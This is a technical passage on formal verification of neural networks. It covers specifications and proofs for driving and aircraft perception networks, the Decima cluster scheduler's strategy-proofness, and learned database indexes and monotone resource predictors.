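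Raising ε does not turn local robustness into a specification about real driving. When a sign shifts by one pixel, every pixel on its edge may change from nearly white to nearly black, so ε would have to be close to 200 to include this harmless change. The specification is impossible to satisfy at such a large ε, because a grey image with all values at 128 differs by at most 128 from every photograph. A network that was robust at ε = 128 around both a stop sign and a speed limit sign would have to give the grey image both labels.

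### Changes that happen on the road

A better specification describes the change itself. If a cloud moves away, all pixels get brighter together, so one number α describes the result:

x = x₀ + α, with 0 ≤ α ≤ α_max.

Developers can treat this formula as an extra first layer of the network, which then has a single input. Other changes work similarly. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with a uniform grey A, as in x = (1 − t)x₀ + tA, and blur mixes each pixel with the average of its neighbours. The range of each parameter can come from the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. The proof covers only images these formulas can produce, which may differ from real ones. Real fog, for example, hides distant objects more than near ones, so a more faithful model would need the distance to the object shown in each pixel.

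Camera movement is harder, because each pixel takes its new value from a different place in the original image. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, developed a method for it at the air-taxi company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. When a camera photographs a flat surface from two positions, a formula called a homography relates the two images. Traffic signs and road markings are flat, so the method suits them. Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. A pixel in column u of the new image then takes its value from column

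u₀ = c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − c) sin ψ)

of the old one, where c is the central column and f the focal length in pixels. For the central column this reduces to c + f tan ψ, so with a focal length of 60 pixels, a turn of 5 degrees shifts the image there by about five pixels.

The method turns this into bounds that a verifier can use.

1. For each pixel, combine the formula with the original image to get the pixel's brightness as a function of ψ. The curve is usually irregular, since the pixel may pass from a black letter to a white background and on to a grey sky.
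2. Divide the range of ψ into parts, calculate the brightness at sample angles in each part, and fit a straight line below the samples and another above them. These lines are not yet proven bounds, because the curve may cross them between the samples.
3. Work out from the geometry how fast the gap between line and curve can change, say by at most L per degree. If the gap is J₁ at one angle and J₂ at another, it cannot exceed (J₁ + J₂)/2 + L·d/2 anywhere between them, where d is the distance in degrees. Divide the range further until this limit is close to the largest gap actually found.
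4. Shift each line by that amount. It now provably stays on its side of the curve.
5. Pass the lines for all pixels to a verifier, with ψ as a variable they share.

Durand and colleagues tried six camera movements on 100 images from each of three data sets, using networks from the competition. The images come without camera data, so the team had to estimate the focal length. The movements given in degrees and metres are therefore only approximate for a real camera.

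| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting sideways, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Turning up or down, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turning left or right, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Moving along each of three axes, up to 1 m | 50%, 73%, 53% | 21%, 83%, 24% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The verifier tries to prove that an image keeps its correct label as the camera moves within a given range. The share of images for which it succeeds depends heavily on that range. For images of digits, the share is 76 per cent when the camera turns left or right by up to 1 degree, and zero when it turns by up to 10 degrees.

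The zeros for traffic signs are weaker evidence about camera movement than they seem. The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign queries. For the rest, it reached a verdict about the straight-line bounds, which also admit images that no camera movement produces, so a failed proof does not always mean that camera movement causes a wrong label. The traffic-sign networks in the competition also tend to fail when pixels change by a single level, so they are unlikely to pass a test in which the whole image moves. Durand and colleagues refer to the known brittleness of these networks. The experiment would be more informative with a traffic-sign network that is robust to pixel noise.

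A turning camera also brings things into view that were outside the photograph. Durand and colleagues filled these missing areas with black, and for CIFAR-10 they compared this with reflecting the image at its edge. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, the proof succeeded for 34 per cent of images with black and 42 per cent with reflection. For the traffic signs, reflection made no difference. For sideways movement, the method also assumes that nothing stands in front of the sign, so the proof does not cover a lamp post that comes into the line of sight.

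Joby's own interest is in aircraft, and the team also checked a network that determines whether a runway is visible during a landing approach. The verifier certified 16 per cent of test images for movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1 degree. The developers had not trained the network for robustness.

Verifiers can prove a high share of specifications if the camera movement is small enough. In the competition benchmark MetaRoom, networks classify objects in images of 32 × 56 pixels from an indoor robot. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 specifications in 2026 and refuted six. The benchmark's description lists camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. The specifications give each pixel its own range over the whole movement and ignore the connection between pixels. This is sound, but the ranges soon become too wide as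 the movement grows.

Some changes, such as dirt on a lens, have no convenient formula. A generative network can learn such a change from examples, and the verifier then treats the generator and classifier as one network. Any mistakes the generator has learned become part of the specification. The competition includes one such benchmark, in which a generator slants handwritten digits. Six tools settled all 72 queries in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

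### Boxes around objects

A car has to know where an object is as well as what it is. Object detectors therefore output a box, and developers measure its quality by intersection over union, or IoU. This is the area that the predicted box b shares with the true box t, divided by the area that the two cover together:

IoU(b, t) = area(b ∩ t) / (area(b) + area(t) − area(b ∩ t)).

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which boxes of area 6 and 9 share an area of 1, so the IoU is 1/14. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, used IoU to specify a requirement for a network that finds the runway during landing. The IoU must be at least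 0.5 for every permitted change to the image.

An ordinary verifier can compute a range for each of the four coordinates of the predicted box. The remaining step is to find the lowest IoU of any box within these ranges, and IoU is not linear. Plain interval arithmetic again gives bounds that are too loose. For example, if the true box is a square with sides of 10, and the predicted box matches it except that its right edge lies between 8 and 10, the actual IoU is between 0.8 and 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that the intersection and union are both computed from the same edge, and gives a range from 80/120, or about 0.67, to 100/80, or 1.25, which is impossible.

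Cohen and colleagues noticed that the IoU falls whenever a coordinate moves away from its true value, whatever the other three are. The box with the lowest IoU therefore has each coordinate at one end of its range, which leaves at most 16 boxes to compare. Comparing them gives the exact minimum with almost no computation. For one level of noise, the method raised the share of certified runway images from 25 to 97 per cent with the same underlying verifier.

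The team tested 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, scaled to 256 × 256 pixels.

| Change to the image | Size, as a fraction of full brightness | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes independently | 0.0004 | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 27.8% |
| All pixels change together | 0.004 | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 66.7% |

These changes are tiny. An ordinary camera distinguishes 256 levels of brightness, so if the network's inputs run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0004 is a tenth of one level and the largest change in the table is about two levels. The region around each image in the first row therefore contains almost no other image that such a camera could produce, although scaling can create values between the levels. The brightness results are closer to real conditions, but a passing cloud changes an image by far more than two levels.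 The proofs show that the method works, but they give little assurance about the detector, which Cohen and colleagues themselves call a toy model.

The analysis also showed that, along one landing approach, the bounds were worst when the aircraft was far away and the runway was small in the image. There, with a brightness change of half a level, the guaranteed IoU fell as low as 0.34. The team suggests that developers could respond with a safety net or certified training. It also asks at what distance and with what threshold we should expect the detector to be stable. The answer can't be determined from the network alone because it depends on how the rest of the system uses the box.

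A second network takes the part of the image inside the detector's box and locates the corners of the runway. An earlier study had found that such a network was certifiably stable on all test images only for noise of up to 0.00000001, while the detector tolerated 0.0002. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller number as a naive estimate for the two stages together. Even this seems optimistic, because a slightly different box gives the second network a differently cropped image, and a proof about noise in a fixed crop does not cover that.

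The specification also assumes a single runway and covers only the highest-scoring box. A street may contain thirty objects, and a detector normally also removes overlapping boxes. Cohen and colleagues leave that step, and standard detectors such as YOLO, to future work.

### A generative model in place of the camera

All the specifications so far start from particular photographs. A simulator offers a way to cover a whole class of scenes. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, observed that developers already train and test perception networks with simulators, and that a simulator creates each image from a description of the scene. If g is the simulator and s the description, the specification that was impossible to write for pixels becomes

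for all s, if s contains a pedestrian, then N(g(s)) = "pedestrian".

The condition is now easy to state, because the presence of a pedestrian is one of the variables in s. The proof would cover every scene the simulator can generate. However, the verifier also has to analyse the simulator g, and a realistic simulator is a very large program.

A generative network can replace the simulator. It learns to produce an image from a few state variables, such as the distance to the car in front, and a few other numbers that control the rest of the scene. Because it has the same kinds of layers as the perception network, the two form a single network with a handful of inputs, and verification doesn't have to cover arbitrary pixel values.

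Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built a competition benchmark along these lines. The generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Each specification limits all five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimate to stay within a slightly larger range around the given distance. The eight network pairs have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters and use images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 specifications and refuted 12. It is unclear which network is wrong in the counterexamples. If the given distance is 20 metres and the estimate is 30, the second network's estimate may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place. The second network was trained together with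 the generator and is not a perception network from a car, so agreement between the two may partly reflect the joint training.

The best-documented example of the method is TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The version in the competition joins a generator to the controller and has four inputs. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. The other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings.

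Arjomandbigdeli and Bak used this network in a closed-loop analysis. They divided the states into regions and approximated the network in each region by a linear formula plus a margin for the error. The analysis of the aircraft's motion can then work with the simple formula, provided that the network really stays within the margin. That condition is an open-loop specification:

for all states and surroundings x in the region, A·x + b − m₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ A·x + b + m₂.

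With so few inputs, the proofs are no longer the difficult part. In 2026, nine of the thirteen tools settled all 60 queries of this type, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

The verifier cannot check whether the generator produces the images that the real camera will deliver. If the training images contained no skid marks, wet patches or low sun, the generator will probably produce none, and the proof does not apply to a taxiway that has them. The generator can also produce an image that no camera would, in which case the verifier may report a counterexample that does not matter.

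### Assuming a limit on the perception error

The closed-loop analysis of TaxiNet uses only the perception error margin, not the network itself. Developers can therefore first work out how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate and set that limit as a contract between perception and control. They can then look for evidence that the network stays within it.

A simplified braking system shows how this works. A car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at a rate a, so it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Every τ seconds, the network estimates the distance to the obstacle. The contract states that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than e. The car brakes fully as soon as

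estimated distance ≤ v²/(2a) + vτ + e.

If the car does not brake, the estimate is larger than this sum, so the true distance is larger than v²/(2a) + vτ. The car covers vτ before the next estimate, which leaves more than v²/(2a), enough to stop. The car therefore never hits the obstacle if it starts far enough away. At 20 metres per second, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, ten estimates a second and an error of up to 3 metres, the car must brake when the estimated distance is 25 + 2 + 3 = 30 metres or less.

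Under this calculation, underestimating the distance to an obstacle causes needless braking but no collision, so the safety contract does not have to exclude it. Missing an obstacle is equivalent to estimating an infinite distance, which violates the contract.

The proof does not require a formula for what an obstacle looks like, but it relies on the contract holding for every image the camera may deliver, which is now the difficult part to establish. The contract could be proved using a generator, with the weakness just described, or it could be tested. If 3,000 independent test images contain no violation, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below 0.1 per cent. At ten images a second, that still allows one violation every 100 seconds on average. A single bad estimate may do no harm if the next is good, but consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so errors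 are likely to occur in succession. With testing, the proof about braking depends on a statistical claim about perception, and the overall assurance cannot be stronger than that claim.

### The size of the networks

The networks in these experiments are small and take small images. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* notes that driving networks often take images with millions of pixels. The detector in the competition takes images with 2,704 pixels, about 1/740 as many as in a two-million-pixel image.

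Even VGG-16, the competition's image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes only about 50,000 pixels. One benchmark from Collins Aerospace comes close to the size of a real camera image, with 1.2 million input values, about as many as a 640 × 640 colour image, but its network has only 1.8 million parameters. In 2026, four tools found counterexamples to all six specifications, and none produced a proof. A tool can find a counterexample in a large image just by running the network and searching with some luck, whereas to prove a specification it has to bound the effect of every pixel.

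Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, the method of Durand and colleagues took about five minutes on average to compute the pixel bounds for the traffic signs, and another hour and a half for the verification. That is fast enough to check a sample of test images before a car goes on sale, but too slow to check each new image on the road.

### Is it worth proving robustness around photographs?

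A sceptic could accept all these proofs and still doubt that they are relevant to driving, because the car will never encounter the test photographs again. The number of images that a proof covers is also misleading. With ε = 1, a 64 × 64-pixel colour image has about 10^5,863 neighbours, far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. Accidents are more likely to come from a scene unlike any in the test set, such as an overturned lorry.

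The traffic-sign classifiers are a mild example of this. The network for 64 × 64 images labelled 96.5 per cent of German signs correctly, but 88.2 per cent of Belgian and 81.5 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the comparison included only sign types also found in the German set. A proof of robustness around every German test image would not have revealed this drop in accuracy.

The case for certifying stability is more modest than the word "certified" suggests. Cohen and colleagues call stability a minimal requirement for having some confidence in the system. A network that changes its answer when the brightness changes imperceptibly has a fault, whatever the scene, and a proof excludes that fault for the images it covers. The proof also makes test results more useful, because it extends a correct answer on one image to the same scene with a little sensor noise or from a slightly different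 angle, if the specification includes those changes.

Test images can also support a conclusion about new images if they are a random sample of what the car will encounter. If a verifier certifies 950 of 1,000 such images, it would probably certify between 93.5 and 96.5 per cent of all images of that kind. This is a statistical estimate, not a proof, and it depends on the sample, so forty clear-weather images of one airport do not support an estimate for any other airport.

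Robustness proofs therefore do not show that a network is safe in unfamiliar scenes, and they should not replace driving tests or justify doing fewer of them. They are more useful for screening, where failures are the most valuable results. Two of the three traffic-sign classifiers had accuracies above 95 per cent and would have passed conventional testing, but the verifier found their faults in at most eight minutes per query.

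## What can be certified about a job scheduler?

The scheduler of a computing cluster, a group of machines that many users share, decides whose work runs next. Its inputs are much easier to write specifications about than camera images, because they are numbers such as how many tasks remain and how long each one takes. The right output is harder to specify. ACAS Xu has a lookup table with the right advisory for each situation, but nobody has such a table for scheduling, because computing the best schedule for a realistic mix of jobs is intractable. Researchers have therefore written specifications that rule out certain decisions but don't determine which job the scheduler should pick.

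### How Decima chooses what to run

Most of this research concerns Decima, a scheduler that Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*. Decima works with Spark, a widely used data-processing system. A Spark job consists of stages, such as reading a table or joining two tables. Some stages need the output of others, so the job forms a graph. Each stage consists of tasks that run the same code on different parts of the data. Worker processes called executors carry out the tasks.

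Hand-written schedulers follow simple rules, such as first come, first served, or equal shares for everyone. Decima uses a graph neural network, which can process graphs of any shape. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, with a penalty that grew with the number of unfinished jobs. It makes a choice whenever executors become free.

1. Each stage v starts with a list x_v of five numbers, including its remaining tasks and their average duration.
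2. The network passes information backwards through each job, from the last stages to the first. It computes e_v = g(Σ f(e_u)) + x_v, where the sum runs over the stages u that directly follow v, and f and g are small neural networks. The result e_v can capture, for example, how much work is held up behind stage v.
3. The network condenses the stages of each job into a job summary, and all the job summaries into a summary of the cluster.
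4. Another small network uses these results to compute a score for each stage that is ready to run. A higher score makes Decima more likely to pick the stage. A further network limits how many executors the job may use.

Decima applies the same small networks to every stage of every job, so it has only 12,736 parameters. On a cluster of 25 machines, it reduced average job completion time by at least 21 per cent compared with hand-tuned rules.

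### What operators want besides speed

An average doesn't show which jobs have to wait. Mao and colleagues found that when each training run ended at a predictable time, Decima learned to put off large jobs until the end, and in continuous operation some jobs then never ran. Ending the runs at random times prevented this. Decima also divides executors unevenly, because some jobs gain little from having more of them.

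*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) lists three properties that users expect in addition to speed. Sharing incentive usually means that each user does at least as well as with a fixed equal share of the cluster. Stability, in queueing theory, means that the backlog does not grow without limit. Strategy-proofness, the only one of the three that the paper verifies, means that a user cannot gain by misreporting what a job needs.

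Strategy-proofness comes from the branch of economics that studies rules people may try to game. If exaggerating a job's size moved it forward in the queue, every user would have a reason to exaggerate, and the scheduler would use false numbers. First come, first served is strategy-proof because it ignores job size. No argument this simple works for Decima, because each job's size affects the cluster summary and therefore every score.

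### A specification for exaggerated jobs

Wu and colleagues start from a particular mix of jobs in which the scheduler would pick some job other than job a. The owner of job a may then exaggerate. For each stage i of job a that is ready to run, let d_i be the true total duration of its tasks and t_i their true number, and let d_i′ and t_i′ be the reported values. If p′ denotes the scores that the network computes from the reported values, the specification is:

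if d_i ≤ d_i′ ≤ 20d_i, t_i ≤ t_i′ ≤ 20t_i and d_i′/t_i′ ≥ d_i/t_i for every ready stage i of job a,

then for every ready stage i of job a, some ready stage j of another job has p_j′ ≥ p_i′.

Job a must not come first even if the user inflates the duration and the number of tasks up to 20-fold, as long as the average task does not get shorter. For a stage with 10 tasks that take 100 seconds in total, the user could report 200 tasks and 2,000 seconds. Reporting 200 tasks and 1,000 seconds is not allowed, because the average would fall from 10 seconds to 5.

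This differs from local robustness, which requires the decision to stay the same. Suppose jobs A, B and C have scores of 4, 5 and 3, so B runs next. After A's owner exaggerates, the scores are 3, 2 and 4, so C runs next. The changed decision violates robustness, but the specification holds because A has gained nothing. The specification allows any change in the scores that doesn't put A first, so it also permits a user to delay a rival's job by exaggerating, if a different job runs instead.

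The specification covers only exaggeration, but a user would probably gain more by making a job look smaller, because Decima gets much of its speed from finishing short jobs early. A practical reason to focus on exaggeration is that the durations can come from earlier runs of the same job, and padding a job with useless work is easier than hiding necessary work. But a user could also split a large job into several small ones, which would change the graph that the specification keeps fixed. The specification also doesn't cover the limit on executors, so a user who gets more executors by exaggerating does not violate it.

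### Verifying 140 layers

Decima has few parameters, but a verifier has to write out every use of the small networks as a separate set of layers. For the job mixes that Wu and colleagues studied, this gives a network of 140 layers, with a median of about 5,800 neurons for five jobs and 11,000 for ten. Bound propagation copes badly with such depth, because the slack from each layer carries over to the next. Wu and colleagues built a verifier called vegas that limits this slack by also working backwards from the output:

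1. Compute bounds for every neuron from the input to the output, as in ordinary bound propagation.
2. Assume that the specification is violated, and add this assumption as a condition on the scores.
3. Go back through the layers and calculate, by linear programming, which values each neuron could have if there were a violation.
4. If no value is possible for some neuron, the specification is proved. Otherwise, repeat the forward pass with the tighter bounds.
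5. If further passes stop helping, give the remaining problem to Gurobi, a complete solver, along with the improved bounds.

In a small example from the paper, a violation would require one neuron to have a value of −1.5 or less, but the inputs allow only values from −0.1 to 1. This contradiction proves the specification without splitting any neuron into cases.

A second technique reduces the number of separate proofs. The specification has to hold for every ready stage of job a, and the same small network scores them all. Suppose one of the numbers describing a stage ranges from −2 to 2 for one stage, −1 to 3 for another and 3 to 5 for a third. The verifier first checks an imaginary stage whose number can be anything from −2 to 5. If this stage can never come first, none of the three can. If the proof fails, the verifier removes the stage that widens the range most, here the third, and checks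 it separately. For mixes of ten jobs in which job a had at least four ready stages, this halved the verifier's total running time.

### What vegas found

Wu and colleagues trained their own copy of Decima with the published code and checked 298 queries, with a one-hour limit per query. The table shows how many each version of the method settled, by a proof or a counterexample.

| | Five jobs | Ten jobs | Total |
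|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 66 | 232 | 298 |
| Settled with a forward pass and the solver | 26 | 207 | 233 |
| Settled with one backward pass added | 46 | 224 | 270 |
| Settled with repeated passes | 49 | 226 | 275 |

The backward passes helped most with the five-job mixes, which were harder to settle than the ten-job mixes even though their networks are about half the size. The five-job mixes may be harder because job a competes with fewer other jobs, so more of the comparisons are close.

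The paper's text reports 257 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 28 undecided queries. These add up to 305, but there were only 298 queries, so the table is safer to rely on. The 257 may be a misprint for 250, which would make the sum correct, and the 28 matches the version with one backward pass. Whichever figures are right, most queries ended with a proof, but the counterexamples show that Decima is not strategy-proof.

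The 20 counterexamples are about 7 per cent of the queries. Users could probably cheat Decima less often than that in an ordinary mix of cases, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose moments when the two leading jobs had similar scores and let the owner of the second job exaggerate. However, they did not check whether a job further down the ranking could overtake the leaders.

The method is suitable for examining a scheduler before deployment, but not for checking each decision as it happens. Decima makes a decision in less than 15 milliseconds, while some verification queries were still unresolved after an hour on 32 processor threads.

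### Several decisions in a row

Exaggeration may also benefit a job's owner later. A false report can change which job runs first, which changes the situation for the next decision, and a few decisions later the scheduler may choose the exaggerated job. Wu and colleagues therefore define strategy-proofness over T steps. If a job would not run within the next T decisions when its owner is honest, no permitted exaggeration may make the scheduler choose one of the job's ready stages within T decisions.

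To check this, vegas works out which stages could run first for some permitted report, then which could run second after each of those, and so on. It has to track the earlier decisions, because the same false report must produce the whole sequence. An approximate version that did not track them followed many sequences that could never occur. For one job mix, it followed 203 sequences when only two were possible.

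Tracking everything across a sequence of decisions takes a lot of computation if the verifier writes out the whole network again for each decision. Running a stage changes the graph of only one job, so vegas reuses the calculations for the others. On sequences of five decisions from 55 starting points, vegas finished every run within the two-hour limit, while the version without reuse ran out of time on 15.

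Wu and colleagues then checked strategy-proofness over five steps, with up to 10-fold exaggeration, for the 30 starting points at which the approximate version had followed impossible sequences. Vegas proved the property for 22 of them and found counterexamples for the other 8. The share of failures is higher than for single decisions, but the two samples are not comparable because these starting points came from situations in which exaggeration could already change the next decision.

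They also used the same 30 starting points to investigate why Decima is fast. Moving an executor to a different job takes two to three seconds, so one might expect a good scheduler to keep executors on the same job. Vegas checked whether Decima always stays with a job for at least two decisions in a row when it can. This was true for 13 starting points and false for 17, so Decima's speed must have other causes too.

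All the multi-step results assume that no new jobs arrive. This is reasonable for five decisions, but the method therefore cannot detect the starvation that Mao and colleagues observed, in which large jobs wait forever while new ones keep arriving.

### Earlier checks on a simpler scheduler

A year before vegas, *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) checked DeepRM, a scheduler that assigns processors and memory to jobs in a queue. DeepRM's network has only 20 neurons, and each check took a few seconds. The specifications describe situations in which the right decision seems obvious. In these specifications, a small job needs a tenth of the processors and memory for one time step, and a large job needs all of them for 20 steps.

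| No. | Situation | Required decision | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of the resources are in use, five small jobs are waiting | Start a job | Proved |
| 2 | All resources are free, one large job is waiting | Start it | Violated |
| 3 | All resources are in use, five small jobs are waiting | Wait | Violated |
| 4 | All resources are in use, five large jobs are waiting | Wait | Violated |

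It is unclear which property the paper's one proof establishes. The paper says that property 1 holds, but then describes the result as the scheduler starting a single large job when everything is free, which is property 2.

The violations of properties 3 and 4 look like the most serious, because the network tries to start jobs that there is no room for. They are also the easiest to handle, since ordinary code can reject such decisions. Decima avoids a similar problem by choosing only among stages that are ready to run. Eliyahu and colleagues warn against reading too much into their negative results, because they had to modify the systems for verification and some of the original systems include rules that override the network.

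Property 2 is debatable as a requirement. A large job occupies the whole cluster for 20 steps, so if several small jobs are likely to arrive in the next step, waiting for them could reduce the average completion time. The specification treats waiting as an error.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) returned to DeepRM with techniques for longer sequences of decisions, including invariants.

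### Later tools and repairs

The general verifier Marabou has since incorporated part of vegas. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists the forward and backward passes among the tool's methods for tightening bounds, and reports that Marabou can handle Decima's original architecture.

Other verifiers need a simplified version of Decima. Lin, He and colleagues (2024) retrained it for *NN4SysBench*, a public set of test problems, keeping its original size but leaving out operations that current verifiers do not support. α,β-CROWN took an average of 26 seconds per strategy-proofness query, while Marabou, which ran without a graphics processor, reached the three-minute limit on all of them. Both tools took about 10 seconds on a second specification, which requires that no job start before the jobs whose output it needs. This specification is of little practical interest for Decima,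 which already excludes stages that are not ready. Lin and colleagues say that many of their specifications are desirable rather than mandatory, and that how to write good ones for computer systems is an open question.

Wu and colleagues suggested using vegas during training to make the finished scheduler strategy-proof by construction. *vPALs* (2024) does something similar for networks that predict how applications perform in a cluster but do not choose jobs. It checks whether each network is monotonic and, if one fails, adds the counterexamples to the training data and retrains it. No comparable repair of Decima seems to exist.

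### From one job mix to all of them

In economics, a rule is strategy-proof only if nobody can gain from a false report, whatever the other users do. Each proof by vegas covers one job mix, with every other job's data fixed. Wu and colleagues also define a global version, in which the true durations and task counts may vary over a range while the job graphs stay the same. They did not attempt to prove it, for two reasons. The verifier would need a second copy of the network to check that another job would have come first if the user had been honest. The condition on the average task duration would also no longer be linear, because the true values would be variables too.

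The obstacle of the second copy can be overcome. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) compare two copies of a network over wide input ranges by splitting the task into smaller queries about pairs of outputs. They applied this method to video streaming, wireless networks and congestion control, but not to job scheduling, where the networks are much deeper.

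*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) criticises hand-written specifications, including those for job schedulers, for leaving much of the input space unchecked. The paper's program derives specifications from examples with known correct outputs. This method is hard to apply to Decima, which learned by trial and error because nobody knew the correct decisions.

For hand-written schedulers, proofs about all job mixes are possible because the rules are short. In *A Comparative Formal Verification Framework for General-Purpose CPU Scheduling in Rocq*, Fatima, Minhas and Rashid (2026) used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, on six rules for sharing a processor. They proved that first come, first served empties a waiting list of any length n in n steps if no new jobs arrive. They have not yet proved that the rule Linux used by default for many years is fair, or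 that it eventually gives every waiting process a turn.

A proof for Decima would also have to cover different job graphs. Wu and colleagues point out that the number of job mixes below a given number of stages is finite, so a verifier could in principle check each one. But the jobs in their study averaged about nine stages, and nine stages can depend on each other in about 3.4 billion different ways. Many clusters run the same jobs repeatedly, so their operators would need proofs only for those jobs' graphs, though still for every combination of jobs that might be waiting at once.

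## What can be certified about networks that manage data-centre resources?

Some data-centre tasks have a right answer, though nobody knows the best decision for a busy job scheduler. A database record, for example, sits at one position, so a network's prediction of that position can be checked for accuracy. In *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems*, Tan, Zhu and Guo (2021) called networks inside computer systems a perfect fit for verification because they are usually small and their inputs and outputs have clear meanings. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*. They point out that it is hard to call any choice of video quality incorrect, even when the states of the connection and the video player's buffer are known. Which view fits depends on the task, and specifications get weaker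 as the right answer becomes less certain.

### Finding a record in a database

A database often stores its records in the order of a key, such as a customer number, and uses an index to find a key's position. The traditional index, a B-tree, narrows the position down step by step. A learned index predicts the position with a network, and the database then searches the neighbouring slots. If it searches ε slots in each direction, the prediction must be within ε slots of the true position.

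Let pos(x) be the position of key x or, if the database doesn't contain x, the position at which it would belong. The specification is

for all keys x, |N(x) − pos(x)| ≤ ε.

Absent keys matter because people ask for ranges. A request for all orders numbered 5 to 12 must start in the right place even if there is no order 5. The designers of the original learned index tested every stored key and substituted a B-tree for any model whose error was too large. This limits the error for stored keys, but the output for absent keys can be arbitrary, as *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) notes.

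The function pos(x) is a staircase, so Tan and colleagues split the specification into one condition per stored key. If the keys 2, 8 and 14 are at positions 0, 1 and 2, the condition for key 8 is

if 2 < x < 14, then 1 − ε ≤ N(x) ≤ 1 + ε.

A network that predicts position 3 for key 8 is two slots off and fails for any ε below 2.

A database can handle absent keys without a proof, for example by using exponential search, which looks further and further from the predicted position until it has enclosed the place where the key belongs. The search finds that place however bad the prediction was, so the correctness of the answer doesn't depend on the network. A proof then guarantees only that the search is short.

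The error bound proved for an index also grows predictably as the data changes. Inserting or deleting one record moves any other record by at most one position, so after k changes the error is at most ε + k. The database can widen its search accordingly until someone retrains the network.

### Training until the proof succeeds

Tan and colleagues built a program called Ouroboros that produces networks with a proof attached. It works in a loop:

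1. Train a network on the data.
2. Run a verifier. If the specification holds, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexamples and work out the right answer for each. For an index, this means pretending to insert the key and noting where it would go.
4. Add these examples to the training data and start again.

The test used 190,000 different whole numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 million. In the first stage of the index, a network with two layers of 16 neurons chose one of ten linear models. In the second stage, that model predicted the number's position. The first stage passed immediately, though its specification allowed it to choose a neighbour of the correct model.

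The linear models were harder to train. Six of the ten passed immediately with ε = 100. Whenever a model still failed after five retrainings, the team loosened its ε by 50. Three models passed after six retrainings, with ε = 150, and the last passed after 13, with ε = 200.

In an index, ε determines only how far the database has to search, so a proof for 200 slots is still useful, although the wider range makes searches slightly slower. Loosening a requirement until the network meets it would be alarming in a collision-avoidance system.

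The experiment is better evidence about training than about verification. A linear model with one input takes its extreme values at the ends of an interval, so evaluating it at those two points is enough to check each condition. A program could also have tested all million possible keys, much as Christensen and colleagues tested every grid point of their collision-avoidance tables. A verifier is needed when there are too many possible keys to list and the models aren't linear. Tan and colleagues also chose evenly spread keys because such keys are the easiest case, and warned that the loop may never succeed if the specification is too strict.

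Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, trained verified networks for five applications. Taking the specification into account during training made the cycle of training and verification 2.8 times faster on average.

### Estimates that should move in the right direction

Before a database runs a query, it estimates how many rows the query will return, known as the query's cardinality, and uses the estimate to choose a method. Nobody knows the exact number in advance, but a wider query can't return fewer rows. If N(a, b) is the estimated number of customers aged between a and b, the specification is

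for all a, b, a′ and b′, if a′ ≤ a ≤ b ≤ b′, then N(a′, b′) ≥ N(a, b).

This form of monotonicity rules out contradictory estimates but not inaccurate ones, since a network that estimates a thousand rows for every query satisfies it. An inaccurate estimate makes the query slow but doesn't change its result.

A network that allocates memory or processors to an application should satisfy a similar condition. Let x be the application's own load and s everything else that the network takes into account:

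for all s, x and x′, if x ≤ x′, then N(x, s) ≤ N(x′, s).

More load then never leads to a smaller allocation. Again, a network with constant output satisfies the formula, even if that output is too small for every application. The property is therefore useful only together with a lower limit on the allocation, which ordinary code can enforce by replacing any smaller output with the minimum.

*vPALs* applies the idea to networks that predict an application's response time, which a cluster manager can use to decide when to move the application off a crowded machine. The inputs include Linux's "pressure stall" figures, which give the share of time that tasks spend waiting for a processor or for storage. The specification requires that the predicted response time never fall when the pressure rises. If a network violates this requirement, the manager may leave an application on an overloaded machine.

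The team, from Huawei and the University of Cambridge, collected 26,157 samples from 293 combinations of workloads and used Ouroboros to train one network per application. For comparison, the team trained a second network for the same number of rounds without verification.

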